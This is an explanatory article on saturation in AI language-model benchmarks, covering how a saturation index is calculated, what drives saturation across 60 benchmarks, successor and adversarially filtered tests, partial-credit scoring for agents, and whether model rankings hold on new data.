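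Akhtar and colleagues leave the human score out of their definition of saturation because it is often missing or inconsistently measured. They call a benchmark saturated if its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the ceiling, and stagnated if the models are tied at a lower level. A stagnated benchmark can start to separate models without any change to its questions, as ARC-AGI-3 did when scores rose sharply within months.

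### The saturation index, step by step

To measure how tightly the leading models cluster, Akhtar and colleagues calculate an index between 0 and 1:

1. They take the scores of the five best models and keep the highest, s₁, and the fifth, s₅.
2. They replace the number of questions, n, with an effective number, n^α. They set α to 0.5, which makes it the square root of n.
3. They estimate the standard error of the difference between the two scores as SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α).
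4. They divide the difference by this error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
5. The index is exp(−R²). It is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the difference outgrows the error.

Take a test with 198 questions, like GPQA Diamond, on which the first model scores 95% and the fifth 93%:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 14.1 | 198 |
| Standard error | 8.9 points | 2.4 points |
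| R | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Index | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Akhtar and colleagues' label | Very high | Moderate |

The same scores on the same test can therefore count as either very high or moderate saturation. Under ordinary sampling theory, α would be 1. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with α at 1 the largest would almost always look unsaturated.

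For this example, a simple count is more informative than either index. The first model gets 188 questions right and the fifth gets 184. The evidence for the first model would be strongest if the fifth missed every question the first missed, plus four more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, the four questions that only one of them got right would all favour the same model one time in eight. The test therefore can't reliably tell them apart, whichever α is used.

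The saturation labels obscure when models are statistically tied. By the researchers' own criterion, a difference counts as real at the 95% level only if R is above 1.96, which corresponds to an index of 0.02. The first and fifth models are therefore statistically tied on benchmarks with "moderate" saturation and across most of the "low" range.

The choice of α matters even more on larger tests. This table adds the value for α = 1 to five of the study's examples:

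| Benchmark | Questions | First minus fifth, points | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

With α at 0.5, the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam count as 50, so even a lead of 11.4 points isn't significant. That seems far too cautious. But leaderboard scores also vary with prompts and settings, which the usual formula doesn't account for, so α = 1 probably makes the differences look too certain.

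When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% kept their label. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing benchmarks, but poor for deciding whether a particular benchmark can still tell models apart.

### What 60 benchmarks have in common

The study covers 60 text benchmarks, chosen mainly from those that appear in at least five reports by major AI developers. Of these, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as highly saturated, and 14 of those had 0.9 or more. Setting α to 1 would lower every index, so fewer than 29 benchmarks would probably count as highly saturated.

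A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five. This trend isn't statistically significant on its own. It fits the idea that developers gradually adapt their models to a fixed test, but the study can't show that this is the cause.

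Test size affects the index partly because of how the index is calculated. If the scores stay at 95% and 93% and the test grows from 198 questions to 19,800, the index falls from 0.95 to 0.61 without any change in the models. A longer test does separate models better, but the correlation between test size and the index adds little evidence for that.

Hiding the test questions made no clear difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent it. SQuAD 2.0 supports that conclusion, since its top two entries are six exact matches apart on questions that Stanford never published. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out a benefit. If private tests saturated at a rate of 25%, half the rate of public ones, a group of four would still include at least two saturated tests about a quarter of the time.

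The comparison between 28 multiple-choice tests and 31 open-answer tests is more reliable because the two groups are similar in age. It also showed no clear difference in the share of saturated tests, but with groups this small, a difference of 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of the same age. The speaker from Epoch AI attributes GPQA's two useful years to the money and effort spent on it. This is plausible, but tests in the study whose questions were written in different ways also differed in age, and GPQA is a single case.

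The study's data contain at least one error, listing GPQA Diamond with 564 questions instead of 198. With the listed scores of 87.7% for the first model and 82.9% for the fifth, correcting the number raises the index from 0.80 to 0.88, which doesn't change the label.

### Ties at a low score

The index takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so a test can get a high index however low its top score is. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 with models that score about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues treat this as stagnation, but the index alone can't distinguish stagnation from a real ceiling of 79%.

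Majumdar (2026) uses such cases in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* to argue that some tasks have a low ceiling for every model. The paper defines a task's ceiling as I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. In arithmetic, the input determines the right output, so the ceiling is 1. In creative writing, the best output also depends on the reader's taste, which isn't in the input, so the ceiling is lower.

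Majumdar applied the index to coding, mathematics, question-answering and writing benchmarks. The highly saturated mathematics tests all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing tests had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one were highly saturated. Two older tests with ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC, were also saturated at low scores.

This pattern fits the theory, but it would also arise if the models at the time shared a weakness, or if developers had stopped running their best models on old tests. Tests of writing also often rely on judges, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that judges' scores need a different error estimate. The evidence for a low ceiling would be stronger if scores stayed flat through several generations of better models.

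### Harder and longer tests

When models saturate a benchmark, researchers usually replace it with a harder one. SuperGLUE replaced GLUE and left out tasks that BERT could already do, but models still surpassed its human score 20 months after its release, only five months longer than the 15 they took on GLUE.

MMLU-Pro, the successor to MMLU, has harder questions and up to ten answer options instead of four. The extra options help by lowering the score a model can get by guessing. If models guess whenever they don't know the answer, a two-point difference between them on four options grows to 2.4 points on ten. Any further improvement in telling models apart must come from the questions themselves. These are still text-only, easy to grade, and answerable by human experts within hours, a format that Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls obsolete.

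In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) tested the effect of raising a benchmark's pass mark while keeping the same tasks. They studied agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with open-ended scores. A pass mark at the median human contestant's score couldn't separate the ten best of the newer models. A pass mark at the winner's score split them into two groups, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every contest. Raising the pass mark shifted the range of ability the test could measure without widening it. A real successor benchmark also has new tasks, which the experiment didn't include.

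Replacing benchmarks also makes progress harder to track. Dong and colleagues checked the reports released with 57 flagship models and found that only a third of a model's results on agent tests were comparable with those of the same company's previous flagship.

A longer test avoids some of these problems. By the usual formula, a test needs about 1,080 questions for the difference between 95% and 93% to be significant, or five and a half times as many as GPQA Diamond. If the cost grew in proportion from GPQA's $120,000, it would be around $650,000. That is a lot for a university group to spend on detecting a two-point lead, though not for a large AI company.

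### Questions written against current models

Dynabench is a platform for building tests in rounds. In each round, people write questions that a current model gets wrong, and others check them. The next round uses a stronger model, so the test can get harder as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues cite Dynabench as a design that resists saturation, but it isn't among the 60 benchmarks they measured.

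Humanity's Last Exam shows a weakness of this approach. Four of the models used to filter its questions scored between 2.7% and 8.0% at launch. With 2,500 questions, the gap between the lowest and highest scores is too large to be sampling error, but it may partly reflect how much each model's answers vary between attempts rather than how much it knows. Such a test may therefore be a poor way to rank the models used to filter it. Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. And if each round has new questions, scores from different rounds can't be compared directly.

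Regularly adding new questions that aren't aimed at a particular model doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will keep telling models apart either. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both do this, and both had a high index. New questions reduce the chance that a model has seen the answers, but they don't make a score on 1,000 questions any more precise.

### Retiring a benchmark

Vals AI has archived GPQA Diamond and no longer runs it on new models, because performance has saturated. In its final ranking of September 2026, the first and fifth models were only three questions apart. The fifth, Gemini 3.7 Flash, took 9 seconds per question, compared with 66 for the first, and that difference in speed may matter more to a user than the difference in score.

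Archiving the test makes sense for the leading models, but it still separated smaller models well. GPT-5 Mini scored 80% and GPT-5 Nano 63%, a difference far too large to be chance. New small models won't get a comparable score now that the test is archived.

A retired test also needs a replacement. Epoch AI suggests that new tests drop at least one part of the old format, by using images, taking much longer, having answers that are hard to grade, or going beyond what human experts can do. In one quick trial, its staff photographed the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models got around 40%. For tasks beyond human ability, Epoch AI collects mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check but which no human has solved, so there is no human score to pass.

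### Credit beyond a pass

Most tests of agents record only whether a run passes. Dong and colleagues found that this is often why the best agents look equally good. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the top ten score within 3.6 points of each other and are statistically tied, although no agent solves more than about 80% of the tasks.

Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Correcting for this reversed the order of 8 of 18 pairs of neighbouring agents in the ranking. Removing the same share of passing solutions at random reversed about as many pairs, so the order of neighbours was already mostly noise.

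For tasks that produce a measurable quantity, Dong and colleagues propose this score for every valid run:

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3

The score is log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base), where J is the agent's result, J_base is a baseline and J_ref is a strong human or expert result. Suppose the baseline program takes 80 seconds and an expert's version takes 20. An agent that matches the expert scores 1. One that gets the time down to 10 seconds scores log(1/8) / log(1/4) = 1.5, and one that reaches 5 seconds scores 2. A pass mark at the expert's level gives all three agents the same credit.

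The researchers scored the same runs with several methods and counted how many statistically distinct groups the leading models formed. In SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune, models try to make code faster, and MLE-bench consists of machine-learning contests.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass or fail | Credit up to the reference | Credit beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 48% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
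| AlgoTune | 71% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 11% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

On ALE-Bench, nearly half the runs beat the median human, and a score capped at that level hides any differences among them. Partial credit below the human level didn't help there. On SWE-fficiency and MLE-bench, where pass or fail already separated the models, credit beyond the reference added nothing. Such credit mainly helps on tests where many runs already reach the maximum score.

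Partial credit can also help separate models when their scores are close to zero. On the software test *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), four models fully completed only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, but their partial-credit scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three. When a judge awards some of the credit, the result can depend on the judge. In the multi-turn part of *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking tasks, Opus led on average credit with one AI judge and Gemini led with another, by 0.571 to 0.566, though neither lead was statistically secure.

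All of this is harder to apply to reading and science tests. Dong and colleagues found a measurable quantity in 18 of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and in none of the 80 tasks they sampled from three other agent tests. A GPQA answer is either right or wrong. SQuAD's F1 gives partial credit, but only up to a perfect match with the reference answer, so an answer better than the crowdworker's earns no extra credit.

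### What rankings can still show

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is model rankings, not scores. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that scores misrepresent what models can do. But rankings often stay the same on new data even when scores change.

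The best evidence that model rankings carry over to new data comes from image recognition. Hardt's group built ImageNot, a dataset as different as possible from ImageNet except in its size and number of categories. The group chose images from a noisy collection of web pages by their captions, without checking the pictures. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, well-known model designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets. Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern on SQuAD with Wikipedia text. Models scored lower on new questions, but those with higher original scores still tended to do better.

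Hardt thinks that rankings of language models are less reliable because developers train the models on different and often undisclosed data. A weaker model may come out ahead because it has seen more material like the test. The proposed remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same practice data before testing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this idea with a method that needs no separate training data. Rankings on two tests of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and MathQA, disagreed at first but became much more consistent after every model had the same preparation. However, preparing the models requires access to their parameters or a training service, which outsiders often lack for the leading models.

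The other problem is how to combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on one task and B beats A on another, so their average ranks are equal. If a weak model C is added and beats A on the second task, A drops to third there and B takes the overall lead, although neither A nor B has changed. GLUE and SuperGLUE avoid this particular problem because they average scores instead of ranks.

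Even a reliable ranking method needs differences large enough to measure. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across subjects. A model far ahead on one test is therefore likely to be ahead on others, but this correlation doesn't help rank five models whose scores are three questions apart.

Hardt's argument also covers only comparisons between models. Hardt writes that test scores are especially misleading when they are used to compare people with machines. For example, XLNet tied with practised human readers on SQuAD but trailed them on product reviews. A benchmark can rank models in an order that holds on new texts and still misplace people in that ranking.
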